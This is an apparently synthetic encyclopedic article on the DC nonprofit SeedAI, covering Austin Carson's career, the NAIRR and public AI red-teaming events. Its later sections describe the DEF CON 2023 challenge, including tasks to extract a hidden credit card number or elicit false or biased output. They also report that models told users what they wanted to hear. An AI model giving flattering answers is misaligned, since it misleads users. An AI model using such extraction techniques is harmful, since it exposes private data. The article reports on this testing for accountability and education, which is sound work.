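# SeedAI: how Austin Carson founded it and how it has changed

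## Austin Carson's career and the founding of SeedAI in 2021

SeedAI is a small nonprofit in Washington, DC, that works to spread access to artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a few companies and regions and to help US policymakers understand the technology. Austin Carson, a former congressional aide who had set up the chip company Nvidia's government affairs office in Washington, launched it in October 2021, according to *Austin Carson*, a profile in TheBridge's directory of people in technology policy. In *Advancing AI Readiness with SeedAI's Austin Carson and Joshua New*, a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the hosts introduced SeedAI as a nonprofit focused on "AI readiness" in the United States.

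SeedAI is a 501(c)(3) charity under US tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts and it may do only limited lobbying. Each year it files a Form 990, a public return that reports its income, spending, officers and board. It has often worked with the Congressional AI Caucus, an informal bipartisan group of House members interested in AI. Unlike a committee, a caucus has no formal role in passing bills. Members use it to learn about a subject and find allies. Most of SeedAI's later work involves large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text that answer in ordinary language, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

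### Congress, TechFreedom and Nvidia

Carson studied journalism and started in Congress as a communications aide. He told Niki Christoff, host of the podcast Tech'ed Up, in the 2022 episode *No, Your Computer Isn't Listening to You* that he was the "token nerd" of every office he worked in. His first legislative director, the aide who runs an office's work on bills, was tired of hearing about technology and asked him to take over the subject. He became a senior policy adviser to Representative Blake Farenthold and then legislative director to Representative Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee. In McCaul's office he managed the legislative staff and handled only technology issues himself. He also co-founded the Congressional Tech Staff Association, a bipartisan group for aides who work on technology policy.

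In a 2022 talk for Quorum, a public-affairs software company, transcribed as *Building AI Across America*, Carson said he had spent about six and a half years in Congress. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank launched in 2011, announced that he would leave Congress the following week to become its first executive director. Its list of posts dates the announcement to 31 January 2017, so he must have started in Congress around the summer of 2010.

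The think tank's correct name is TechFreedom, which appears in its own announcement and which Carson uses in his talks. Some biographies call it the "Technology Freedom Institute", including NVIDIA's *Austin Carson* and *Austin Carson* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). These two share most of their wording, so they count as a single piece of evidence.

In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, Carson (2025) recalled that around 2017, while he ran the think tank, he was already discussing early language models and looking for a way to get Congress to study their risks in military use. He also wanted to start a project much like SeedAI. A mentor suggested that he talk to Nvidia about it, and Nvidia offered him a job instead. He stayed for three and a half years, until the end of 2021, so he joined around mid-2018.

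Nvidia designs the processors on which most developers train their AI systems. In the Quorum talk, Carson estimated that these processors handled 80 to 90% of all AI training. His job was to build Nvidia's government affairs department in Washington, and he decided that the most useful thing it could do was teach officials how AI works and what it needs. By his rough guess, lobbying never took more than about 3% of his effort. He spent most of the rest learning what each aide needed for their boss, their district and their own career, and then explaining the technology in those terms. As McCaul's "AI guy", he had been embarrassed by how little he knew compared with the experts who briefed him, and he thought many aides avoided the subject for the same reason.

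### The University of Florida project

Carson traces the design of SeedAI to a project that began in his last year and a half at Nvidia. In July 2020 the company and the University of Florida announced a joint investment in AI. According to the university's *UF announces $70 million artificial intelligence partnership with NVIDIA* (2020), Chris Malachowsky, a Florida graduate and co-founder of Nvidia, gave $25 million; Nvidia gave another $25 million in hardware, software, training and services; and the university added $20 million.

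The centrepiece was an extension to HiPerGator, the university's existing supercomputer. The extension consisted of 140 Nvidia machines with 1,120 processors in total, and could perform 700 quadrillion calculations a second (700 petaflops) on AI work. The university also promised to hire 100 more faculty members specialising in AI and to teach the subject across all disciplines. *University of Florida, NVIDIA to Build Fastest AI Supercomputer in Academia*, Caulfield's account of the launch for Nvidia, gives the university's target as 30,000 graduates with AI skills by 2030.

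Carson stressed the importance of data. Florida had many health records, along with the privacy protections and agreements researchers needed to use them. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing AI Education to Every College and Discipline*, a case study of the partnership, the university and the company used the new computer to train GatorTron, a language model that interprets doctors' notes. The training used 82 billion words of text and took seven days.

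The project soon cost more than first announced. By January 2021 the university was describing an $80 million partnership with Nvidia. The case study adds $100 million from the state of Florida for a new data centre and $15 million a year for the 100 faculty posts, so the state contributed more than the original gifts. Few universities have a graduate who co-founded the leading maker of AI processors, and not every state would find that much public money, which weakens Malachowsky's claim at the launch that Florida offered a replicable model. Carson joked on the podcast about people who had heard that Nvidia was giving away giant computers and wanted one too. He had to explain that the gift came from Malachowsky.

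What attracted Carson most was the plan to carry the benefits beyond the main campus. According to the University of Florida's *UF offers powerful new NVIDIA supercomputer to students and researchers* (2021), every institution in the state university system could use the computer for teaching at no charge, and researchers elsewhere in the system would pay the same rates as Florida's own. Courses and training followed through separate federal grants, which the University of Florida's *UF's Partnerships with Educational Institutions* (2022) lists:

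- Florida A&M University, a historically Black university, shared a three-year, $1.4 million grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to bring basic AI skills to students outside computer science.
- Miami Dade College, a community college, received $1 million from the NSF to create AI courses with help from Florida faculty.
- Palm Beach State College and the University of Florida received $1 million in federal funding to train teachers and write new course material.

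Miami Dade College's *Artificial intelligence for all* describes how the college took AI courses that the University of Florida had already developed and tested, adapted them for its own credit-granting programme, and trained its instructors to teach them. The college also planned several entry points, for working adults as well as conventional students.

This spread had barely begun when Carson used it as his example. UF/IFAS (2021), the university's agricultural institute, reported the Florida A&M grant on 14 September 2021, a month before SeedAI's launch, and Miami Dade's courses didn't start until the autumn of 2022. Carson left Nvidia because the design was promising, before it had produced results for smaller colleges.

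The project had support in Congress from the start. McCaul, Carson's former employer, called it "a model for building an AI economy for all Americans". Representatives Jerry McNerney and Pete Olson, the co-chairs of the AI Caucus, praised its attention to equal access and named schools and historically Black colleges among the places it could reach. Carson describes his own part only briefly, as a deal that "we" worked out, and the details of his role come only from him.

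### Why he started a nonprofit

Carson concluded from Florida's example that a region needed a computer powerful enough for advanced research, a large body of data that people could lawfully use, money for researchers and teachers, and partnerships to bring the resulting courses to poorer institutions nearby. He wanted to turn these components into a template that each community could adapt to its own strengths, with public and private investors paying for it. He told Christoff that the components together make a seed from which a local AI economy can grow, and SeedAI's name comes from that image.

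Carson did not think he could do this from inside a company. The work required him to deal even-handedly with governments, universities and rival firms, and a nonprofit had no shareholders to answer to. He still saw a role for business. In the Quorum talk, he said one of SeedAI's principles was that everyone should get paid, and he would have welcomed a corporation selling $100 million worth of equipment to a community with a good plan. Such a programme would plainly suit Nvidia too, and Carson regarded overlapping interests like these as the way to get things built.

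In *Written Comments* to the Senate's AI Insight Forum two years after the launch, Carson wrote that he founded SeedAI because he expected AI to transform society and worried that its benefits would go to a few, as he believed had happened in earlier technological revolutions. According to a promotional video he played during the Quorum talk, advanced AI was becoming so expensive that public investment and small organisations could not keep up, which left the choices about it to those who could pay.

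Carson also argued that people who build a system may fail to foresee harms that fall mainly on communities unlike their own. After hearing from people around the country, he estimated that he himself had never considered 20 to 40% of their concerns. By this argument, wider participation would produce better technology as well as a fairer distribution of jobs. He told Christoff that the opportunity resembled China's experience with mobile phones, which had brought a whole new class of people into the digital economy.

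The more immediate reason for founding SeedAI was that congressional offices kept asking Carson, while he was still at Nvidia, how something similar might work for their own districts and constituents. SeedAI was meant to provide the staff and research needed to answer them properly, with answers that would help the offices even when they didn't benefit any particular company.

Carson himself gave all of these explanations after the event. They are broadly consistent, but he had wanted to start something like SeedAI before he joined Nvidia, so Florida seems to have made an existing ambition more concrete.

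In his 2025 talk, Carson recalled acquaintances in Washington calling a nonprofit devoted only to AI "a rifle shot", meaning that its target was too narrow, and asking why he did not found a general technology group. He replied that AI was the entire future of computing. The objection became much less persuasive after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thirteen months after SeedAI's launch. Carson's early interviews support his claim to have seen the change coming. On Christoff's podcast, months before ChatGPT's release, he explained that models built to predict the next words of a sentence had proved able to write articles and computer code.

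### The organisation at birth

SeedAI was active in federal policy before its public launch. In July 2021 the White House science office and the NSF asked for advice on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared supply of computing power, data and tools for researchers and students. They had received more than 80 responses by September. Stanford HAI's 2022 notice for a seminar on two of these responses, *Creating a National AI Research Resource*, lists SeedAI among the three organisations responsible for them.

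The launch event in the autumn covered the same proposal and the NSF's planned technology directorate. Carson invited officials, company representatives and policy analysts, as well as students and start-up founders. Jack Clark, a SeedAI board member, gave a presentation on why AI was moving so fast. According to Carson's later summary, Clark compared AI to a fun house that enlarges some parts of us and shrinks others in ways we do not fully understand.

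SeedAI first officially described itself in its 2021 Form 990, which Siviq reproduces online as *Seedai Inc*. It said its purpose was to "spur the creation" of AI resources across the United States and to build a more diverse AI workforce through research, policy and coordination. It would support AI resource and training centres, and the public-private partnerships behind them, alongside federal efforts. This plan closely resembled the Florida project, but on a national scale. The more recent mission statement on Charity Navigator's *Seedai Inc* keeps the aim of building regional capacity but drops the training centres and adds public participation in how the country governs AI.

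All of this was still only planned in 2021. SeedAI had three volunteers and no employees. It listed its achievements for the year as creating a network, defining its mission, setting up a website and preparing recommendations for policymakers. It spent $14,717, including $13,127 on lawyers, and counted only $250 as programme spending. It reported no lobbying.

The launch event brought in $50,000. Food, drink and other costs came to $32,620, leaving $17,380. SeedAI received another $70,000 in contributions and ended the year with net assets of $72,663.

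The public copy of the return withholds donors' names, but if SeedAI completed the form correctly, a single donor gave the entire $70,000. To measure how broadly the public supports a charity, the form requires it to subtract whatever any one donor gave above 2% of total support. For SeedAI that threshold was $1,400, and it subtracted $68,600, which is possible only with one donor. Two donors giving equal amounts would have produced a subtraction of $67,200. New charities have five years before they must pass this public support test, and SeedAI claimed that grace period.

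The board had three members, who each reported working an average of one hour a week without pay. Carson was president. SeedAI set out to spread AI beyond a handful of companies, and Clark, its secretary, was a co-founder of one of them, Anthropic. According to CSET's *Jack Clark*, he had earlier been policy director at OpenAI. He also wrote Import AI, a weekly newsletter that Carson recommended at almost every opportunity. The treasurer was Shane Tews, a Washington technology policy specialist, listed in the filing as Shannon Tews.

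SeedAI formed in 2021, but the later date of its tax-exemption ruling has caused some confusion about its age. Holdings' *Seedai Inc*, a profile on the site of a nonprofit bookkeeping company, gives June 2022 as the date of the ruling and wrongly lists 2022 as the year of establishment. By the time of the ruling, SeedAI had been operating publicly for about eight months and had begun the regional forums that became its first programme. Carson signed SeedAI's 2021 tax return on 29 August 2022, filing as a 501(c)(3) for the whole of its first year.

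## The first programme: AI Across America and shared research computing, 2022 to early 2023

In June 2022 SeedAI and the Congressional AI Caucus began holding regional forums called AI Across America. The caucus had announced the project along with two new vice chairs: Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican for whom Carson had once worked. The forums were meant to bring together experts from different fields, regions and backgrounds to help make AI education, training and research available across the country. After an exploratory period, the caucus's leaders planned to announce lines of work and possible results.

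Carson said in the announcement that Americans of all political persuasions wanted federal investment in AI research and training in their own communities. He based this on a Morning Consult survey that SeedAI had commissioned, but gave no percentages.

### The four forums

Stanford HAI co-hosted the kickoff at Stanford University on 2 June 2022, and Eshoo, whose district included Palo Alto, was the congressional guest. The invitation on TheBridge's *Community connecting tech, policy and politics* listed 16 participating organisations. Fourteen were companies, ranging from Google, Meta, Nvidia and Palantir to smaller AI firms such as Scale AI and CrowdAI. The other two were Black in AI, a group for Black researchers, and the California College of the Arts. The organisers planned five off-the-record discussions, including one on what communities need to build AI and one on the people and tools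 needed to test it.

The second forum was on 4 August at the South Shore Cultural Center on Chicago's South Side. The speakers TheBridge listed included Representative Robin Kelly, whose district includes part of the South Side, and Erwin Gianchandani, the first head of the NSF's new technology directorate. The others were Will Hurd, a former congressman then on OpenAI's board, and Tyrance Billingsley II, founder of Black Tech Street, a Tulsa organisation that later became a SeedAI partner. The planned topics were the mistakes made with earlier technologies, the barriers that kept people out of AI, and how communities could use new public investment programmes. Both invitations were sent before the events, so some of the people they listed may not have come.

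In his Quorum talk that October, Carson played videos from the two events to show how they differed. At Stanford, he wanted to ask people in the industry how earlier technology had gone wrong and what they had done about the problems they knew of. In Chicago, he wanted to hear what residents had experienced, which local efforts were working, and what potential helpers from outside had misunderstood. He concluded that SeedAI should pair people from the two groups and give them enough teaching material to work together. The videos were SeedAI's own promotional films, about 90 seconds each, so they are weak evidence of what participants concluded.

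Carson and McCaul's guest column in InnovationMap, *Now is the time to plan for the future*, appeared in the week of the Houston forum. They wrote it between the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act in the summer of 2022 and the end of McCaul's ninth term in January 2023. They promised that leaders from government, business and academia would begin forming plans and partnerships for AI education, research and jobs, but they named no participants.

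Carson and McCaul gave McCaul's nearby district as one reason for choosing Houston. They also noted that the city had gained 10.6% more technology workers between 2020 and 2021, and that its metropolitan area had 134,436 people in technology jobs in 2022. The industry had therefore hardly overlooked Houston. Carson presented the programme differently to suit each audience. The column gave much more space to competition with China than the Chicago invitation had, although it also said that SeedAI focused on historically marginalised people.

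A fourth forum took place in Washington, DC. Carson listed it in his 2023 comments to the Senate as part of the programme's first year, but gave no date, speakers or results.

The comments also listed no new training centre or local investment resulting from the forums. Some of the relationships lasted, and the forums were succeeded by student events called Hack the Future, which Carson described as building on them. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2023, SeedAI hosted a panel called "Building AI Across America". The agenda on TheBridge listed a panel of Carson and officials from the Small Business Administration and the University of Texas at El Paso, followed by an AI exercise involving Houston Community College.

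### From local partnerships to a national network

Carson intended the forums as the first step in a larger plan. SeedAI would already know what a local AI economy needs when it brought together a region's colleges, companies, officials and community groups. On Tech'ed Up, he said it would then ask each participant for information or a contribution, which he thought made the effort more than a series of meetings.

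The next step was to look for work that already overlapped. In the Quorum talk, Carson described finding that the oil company Shell and students at a community college were both working on predictive maintenance, which uses equipment data to anticipate faults before a breakdown. He wanted them to work together, which would give the students a real industrial problem and take very little to arrange.

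Where there was enough interest, the region would build a test bed, a shared facility with the computers, data and staff to try out AI systems under realistic conditions. Researchers could study a large language model there in the setting where people would use it. Companies, government agencies, safety-standards experts and nonprofits would take part. Local businesses could use much of the same equipment and expertise to develop products. Carson thought that combining the two uses would keep the project from becoming identified with only safety or only commerce.

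He had a reason for wanting such places. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency, had been holding public sessions on managing the risks of AI. At one of them, the speakers agreed that a system's effects depend above all on where and how people use it. When they turned to large language models, one expert said he would never agree to validate one, because nobody could know enough about what it was doing. Another thought that any model would be obsolete before the testers had finished. Carson was alarmed that the panel then moved on, while companies were already selling the technology.

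By 2023 SeedAI's public description of itself included this idea. Its profile in the SXSW schedule, *Inkling obo SeedAI*, called for "frameworks and environments" in which people could build and evaluate AI and make decisions about it. SeedAI's first tax return had mentioned training centres but not evaluation.

The last step was to connect the test beds into a national network. Carson accepted that the country would need some central computing facility, but he thought the local sites could supply most of the capacity. Programmes under the CHIPS and Science Act could pay for them, so Congress could avoid a fight over billions of dollars for one large contract like JEDI, the cloud-computing deal that the Pentagon cancelled in 2021 after Amazon challenged its award to Microsoft. Spreading out the sites would also give more members of Congress a reason to vote for the network, since each could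 hope for one in their own state or district. Carson said people he respected disagreed with him about how widely to distribute the network.

The plan moved slowly. In his 2023 comments, Carson wrote that SeedAI was still in "early discussions" about an innovation lab to demonstrate the benefits of a federated system, which links separately run facilities. A year later the closest project was in Tulsa. *Testimony of Denzel Wilson* (Wilson, 2024), SeedAI's statement to a Senate subcommittee, described a technology hub there that had won $51 million from the federal Economic Development Administration. SeedAI was advising Black Tech Street on one part of the hub, including the purchase of high-performance computers. The hub had its own backers and purpose, so it was at most a partial trial of Carson's design.

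### The National AI Research Resource

The national network Carson had in mind was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), on which SeedAI had advised the government in 2021. Congress had ordered a task force to design it because much AI research needed more data and computing power than most universities could afford. According to the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023), the task force held 11 public meetings and twice asked the public for information. The White House published the final report on 24 January 2023, and SeedAI hosted a launch event for it.

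The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) proposed a single website where researchers and students could get computing time, data, software, test beds, training and technical help. Users would have to be in the United States or belong to a US organisation such as a university, nonprofit, start-up or small business. The system would have an open part and another with stricter security for legally protected data, such as health records.

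One federal agency would house the programme and fund an independent organisation to manage it from day to day. Federal agencies would choose a range of providers to supply computing and other services. This was close to Carson's idea of linking many separate sites, but the task force was mainly concerned with research, while Carson also wanted the sites to help local businesses bring products to market.

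The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years:

- $2.25 billion for computing, data, software and training, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years.
- $55 million to $65 million a year for the managing organisation.
- $5 million a year for outside evaluation.

Carson thought the total was probably too low, given how quickly generative AI was developing, and he wanted Congress to provide all of it at the start. Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and then decides each year how much money it will get, so an authorised programme can still receive too little. The CHIPS and Science Act avoided this problem for semiconductor manufacturing by supplying the money itself, and Carson asked for the NAIRR to be funded the same way. He argued that the NAIRR was likely to match the economic and security benefits of the CHIPS money dollar for dollar, though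 he offered no calculation. The task force's budget suggests a more practical argument for this, because it depends on buying new equipment every two years and a single bad budget year could leave researchers with ageing machines.

SeedAI once misstated the NAIRR's cost. In September 2024, Wilson correctly told the Senate subcommittee that it would need $2.6 billion over six years, but asked in the closing recommendations for "$2.6 billion a year for six years", which would total $15.6 billion, six times the task force's estimate.

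In the Quorum talk, Carson described critics who had more basic objections to the NAIRR. They believed that a large company would inevitably capture it, or that it would support the wrong kinds of research. Some considered it incompatible with the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House published that month. Carson replied that he agreed with most of the principles, such as making AI safe and giving people some recourse when it harms them. But he thought that general principles could not settle difficult cases, and that for those the country needed somewhere to test systems in context, with the people they might affect taking part.

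This is a good argument for public testing, but it does not address the worry about capture. The design of the NAIRR does more to address it, because several providers would share the work, making it harder for one company to take control, and large companies were not among the intended users. But the largest suppliers would still be well placed to profit, since about 87% of the budget would go on resources and the providers would have to buy processors, most likely from Nvidia, the dominant supplier.

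The NSF launched a pilot of the NAIRR in January 2024. By that September it had 12 other federal agencies and 26 non-governmental partners, according to Wilson, who called it a proof of concept for the full NAIRR. Eshoo and McCaul, the caucus leaders who had helped launch AI Across America, sponsored the CREATE AI Act in the House to make the NAIRR permanent. In September 2024, Lucas told the House science committee that the bill would give the NAIRR legal authorisation (*Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*). SeedAI supported the bill as a first step, to be followed by full funding.

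That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer introduced a new version in March 2025. The Congressional AI Caucus's website lists its four current chairs as Obernolte, Beyer, McCaul and Doris Matsui.

### How Carson briefs congressional staff

AI Across America also used Carson's method from Nvidia of explaining technology in terms of what each aide needed. He starts by finding out how much the aide already knows. In the Quorum talk he sorted aides by their level of interest. Enthusiasts will happily meet any expert, although even they have usually learned about AI from a few meetings and some preparation for hearings. Many others want a working knowledge of AI and a way to use it in their existing work. Aides with little interest may still act on a proposal with a clear benefit, but bringing a company's director of research to see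 them is unnecessary and may be counterproductive.

He also highly values explanations that people can grasp quickly. When he argued with company lawyers over briefing material, he told them it had to be accurate, but readers had to be able to understand it first. A long list of facts from a marketing document would lose those readers.

Carson recommends working through groups that already bring congressional staff together, such as the AI Caucus and the Congressional Tech Staff Association. He says an outside organisation should put real effort into these groups and bring them something new. He had so often heard visitors tell congressional offices to "please use this as a resource" that he banned people from saying it. In his view, the most useful constituents are those already doing the work that a member of Congress wants to support, and finding them takes time spent locally. The forums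 followed this advice closely. The caucus was SeedAI's partner, and the events at Stanford, in Chicago and in Houston were each in or near the district of a member who supported them.

Carson believed that because AI policy was new, small changes could matter a lot. A short provision in a bill might decide which agency received staff or how the government tested a system, without starting a partisan fight. He also found that members of Congress were less likely to divide along party lines on subjects nobody had yet explained to them.

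One risk of this approach is that aides who know little about a subject cannot easily check what they hear, and the first person to explain it strongly influences which policies seem reasonable. Carson's main safeguard was to give the reasons for SeedAI's positions and offer to change them if someone had a better argument. Most of the evidence that the method works also comes from him. He told the Senate that SeedAI's events had informed "hundreds of lawmakers and policymakers", which indicates the size of the audience but not what they did with the information.

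## Public tests of AI models and student events, 2023 to 2025

Carson's planned test beds needed computers, data and staff that few regions had brought together. In 2023 SeedAI turned to public red-teaming, which needed little more than laptops and access to existing models. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the faults. Armed forces have long used red teams to challenge their own plans, and companies hire them to break into their computer networks.

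Wilson told the Senate subcommittee that people can test a chat model without the specialist skills needed to break into a network, because they use it in plain language. He also argued that a larger and more varied group of testers is better at finding a model's shortcomings. This fitted Carson's view that developers may overlook harms to communities unlike their own.

### The pilots and the White House announcement

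SeedAI held the first pilot in March 2023 at South by Southwest, with students from Houston Community College. Sven Cattell designed a prototype that month, he said in *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, the organisers' Business Wire press release about the much larger test that followed. Cattell founded AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists who study the security of machine learning.

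On 4 May, the White House announced that test, to be held in August at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Leaders of the House and Senate AI caucuses and the NSF then made their own announcements, according to *Hack the Future*, DEF CON's notice for a panel with Carson. AI Village (2023) originally named six developers that would supply language models: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere and Meta joined later.

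Wilson credited SeedAI and its partners with persuading the companies to take part. He said this happened after a second pilot in June, although AI Village's announcement had already named most of the companies. The White House probably had more influence. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a report from the event, says the companies agreed only after the White House got involved.

The June pilot took place at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, where SeedAI taught students to look for bias, potential harms and security weaknesses. A few dozen students and amateur enthusiasts attended, according to *Teams of hackers are trying to make AI go rogue* (Griffin, 2023).

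### The Generative Red Team Challenge

Three groups organised the DEF CON test, which they called the Generative Red Team Challenge. AI Village hosted it. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that assesses AI products, led the design of the tasks under its co-founder Rumman Chowdhury. SeedAI focused on bringing in people who would not normally attend a hacker convention. Scale AI built the testing platform, and Microsoft took part but did not supply any of the eight models. Alan Mislove, then an official in the White House science office, wrote that his office had given technical help with the design.

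SeedAI and its partners brought 220 people from 18 states. Carson told the Senate that SeedAI had organised and paid for the students' participation. The organisers' slides describe all 220 as students, but Wilson described a mixture of students and entrepreneurs. Black Tech Street led more than 60 of the group from Greenwood, Tulsa's historically Black business district. Houston Community College led the network of colleges, and the Knight Foundation and other organisations helped find students to sponsor.

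Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to attempt as many of 21 tasks as possible, without knowing which company's model was answering. Participants who thought they had completed a task submitted the conversation, and judges decided whether it earned points. There were seven judges, and the winner had entered five times, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* (2023), a summary of New York Times reporting. The top three scorers each won an Nvidia processor worth about $4,500.

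*Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' slides of early data, lists all the tasks. Some involved factual errors, such as a wrong calculation, an invented place or a false statement about the law. Others concerned private information, bad security advice or stereotypes. The press release linked the tasks to all five principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but the slides match them to only four. No task covered the fifth, that people should be able to turn to a human instead of an automated system.

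Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. The organisers counted 164,208 messages, including the models' replies, so people wrote roughly half. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42%. The slides give an acceptance rate of 45.39%, which does not match their counts. Participants submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded, so neither percentage measures how often the models failed.

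Demand seems to have exceeded the available places. The organisers estimated that 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened on the first day, more than took part in the whole event.

The tasks people chose do not fit well with the argument for a diverse group of testers. The most popular task, which involved a hidden credit card number, accounted for 2,350 conversations, compared with 1,684 for three tasks combined about how models treat demographic groups.

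Still, some participants found faults that an outsider could easily have missed. CyberScoop reported that Carlos Moreno, who leads a Tulsa arts nonprofit, asked a model about an early Oklahoma politician and got a flattering answer that left out the politician's part in passing segregation laws. The Black Wall Street Times (2024) reported that some participants saw answers blaming "Black rioters" for starting the 1921 Tulsa Race Massacre, in which a white mob destroyed Greenwood.

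The evidence on how well beginners did is mixed. An 11-year-old told CyberScoop that he had "broken" about seven models, while a security researcher with 20 years' experience in hacking contests struggled. But a Stanford computer science student specialising in AI won, and the runner-up said he had used what he already knew about generative models. The early data do not separate beginners from experts, so they cannot show how much SeedAI's delegation added.

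### Findings and criticism

Victor Storchan, Chowdhury, Cattell and two co-authors published a fuller analysis in 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints its summary and main findings:

- The most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from ordinary ways of instructing a chatbot. This suggests that developers would struggle to block them without also blocking legitimate use.
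- People can cause errors by accident. When they mention their preferences or personal details, a model may tell them what they want to hear instead of the facts.
- The models did not push users towards more extreme views. They usually matched the harmfulness of the request, which can reinforce what a user already believes, and in a few cases they calmed the exchange.

ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* highlighted another conclusion, that the chatbots were rather hard to trick. By the organisers' counts, about 15% of conversations ended in an accepted submission. But the overall results don't describe any particular product, because the eight systems ranged from research models with little safety training to complete products with extra protections.

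The data also omitted the developers' names, so the public could not compare companies or check whether a particular one had fixed its faults. Cattell told CyberScoop that the organisers' agreements with the companies were more restrictive than he would have liked. Employees of Cohere and Google, both of which had supplied models, helped write the 2024 analysis, and all the design partners could review it before publication. The writers said they had worked independently.

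Outside researchers who wanted early access to the data also had to accept conditions. According to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31* (2023), they had to withhold their papers until 10 February 2024, let the organisers' partners and other stakeholders review the papers before publication, and delete the data afterwards. Humane Intelligence later put a dataset online, which became the basis for a programme that paid cash rewards for finding faults in AI systems.

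The scoring also had weaknesses. The judges disagreed about an answer that rated doctors above people in other professions. Some thought it described the social value of the job, while Chowdhury thought it treated some people as more valuable than others. A participant could also score with a single bad answer, which is weak evidence of how often a language model fails because the model can answer the same question differently each time.

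The following year's challenge at DEF CON was designed to correct this. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), participants had to show that a bad output was statistically likely, and they tested only one model. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people took part and that a panel of the developer's own representatives decided whether each finding required a change to the model's documentation. In 2023 the organisers had promised to give their data to the companies, but the public had no comparable way to see how the companies used it.

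Critics also questioned how much public red-teaming could achieve. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) recognised the DEF CON challenge as an attempt to reduce the expertise required, but argued that a wider range of testers could not make up for missing regulation. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025). They concluded that such events let people judge finished systems but give them no direct say in those still under development.

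One of their interviewees, a community college student with the pseudonym Zuri, welcomed the wider access but feared that companies were "just harvesting data" from people who might not know what they were giving away. Another practitioner said that lists of predefined harms, like the one at DEF CON, help beginners get started but make them less likely to find anything new. Singh and colleagues had a connection to the challenge through the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, one of the two organisations behind their work, which runs the AI Vulnerability Database, a partner in the challenge.

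SeedAI accepted some of these limits. Wilson told the Senate that public red-teaming adds to developers' own testing but does not replace it. Carson wanted a new national advisory body to connect community testing with regulation. He also wanted later events to use open-source models and a platform that did not depend on one cloud company, so that universities and communities could build their own versions. These proposals would have made public testing less dependent on the large developers, but they did not require any developer to act on the findings.

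### Hack the Future

SeedAI announced Hack the Future in October 2023 as a series of local events to teach beginners about AI and let them test models. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, partly funded the series. Carson promised that each community organisation would own the data it generated, which directly addressed Zuri's concern.

SeedAI planned to hold the first event in Greenwood on 26 and 27 October, with more than 300 local people, but it took place on 22 and 23 February 2024. Black Tech Street particularly wanted Black adults from Tulsa who had little experience of AI or were worried about it to attend. Billingsley, its founder, hoped to show them how to use a language model to do their jobs better. He also wanted to train at least 1,000 Black Tulsans for cybersecurity jobs by 2030.

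The Greenwood event combined testing with practical uses. In one exercise, participants used a language model to plan the launch of a business, including its finances and marketing. *Experimental Publics*, an essay that draws on many of the same interviews as Singh and colleagues, treats the event mainly as a way for a community to discuss what it wants from AI, and DEF CON as a mixture of that and product testing. One Greenwood participant thought the event gave beginners too much at once, which they compared to feeding caviar to a baby, and wanted organisers to start simpler and build up gradually.

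The next month, SeedAI brought 47 students from Houston Community College, the University of Houston and Texas Southern University to South by Southwest, where the student programme overlapped with its efforts to reach policymakers. SXSW's *Hack the Future* advertised a full day of panels and networking for policymakers, the technology industry and future AI workers. The Wilson Center's *Hack the Future*, an undated notice, lists Senator Mike Rounds, Representative Ted Lieu and senior figures from Anthropic, Meta and Uber among SeedAI's speakers at the festival.

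Other events followed in Cleveland, with Case Western Reserve University and a law journal, and in Atlanta, with a group called the Dream Machine. By September 2024, Wilson counted nine events reaching more than 250 students. He included DEF CON, although SeedAI had shared the work there and announced the series only two months afterward. If his total also includes the delegation to DEF CON, that group and the 47 students at South by Southwest make up almost all of the students he counted.

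On 11 October 2024 SeedAI introduced a new testing platform at the University of Houston. It had developed the platform with AE Studio, a software company, to make red-teaming as simple as texting. AE Studio's *Behind the scenes at Hack the Future* (2024) reported that more than 80 people attended, most of them new to red-teaming, and that they found hundreds of potential vulnerabilities. As the contractor, AE Studio had an interest in a favourable account, and it did not explain who had checked the findings or whether any developer had received them. It also reported that almost everyone wanted to become more involved in AI, but this does not show whether they did.

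Maciel's *LBCC and SeedAI collab to inform the community about AI* describes an event at Long Beach City College in California on 22 February 2025. The event included an introduction to AI, a red-teaming exercise, and conversations with people who used AI at work, including a US Space Force official. One participant had driven 11 hours from Utah, partly to meet Wilson after seeing him speak elsewhere.

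In one exercise, students tested a chatbot that acted as a hotel assistant. This could teach them how such systems fail, but it was less useful than DEF CON for finding faults in the major developers' products. By then, Hack the Future was closer to a class than to a public evaluation, so its success depended on what students learned. The accounts of these events give only attendance figures and participants' impressions. None compares what students knew before and after, or includes information about their later courses or jobs.

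The most recent Hack the Future event with a readily available public account was in Long Beach, but SeedAI may not have ended the series.

### Grants, colleges and Denzel Wilson's career

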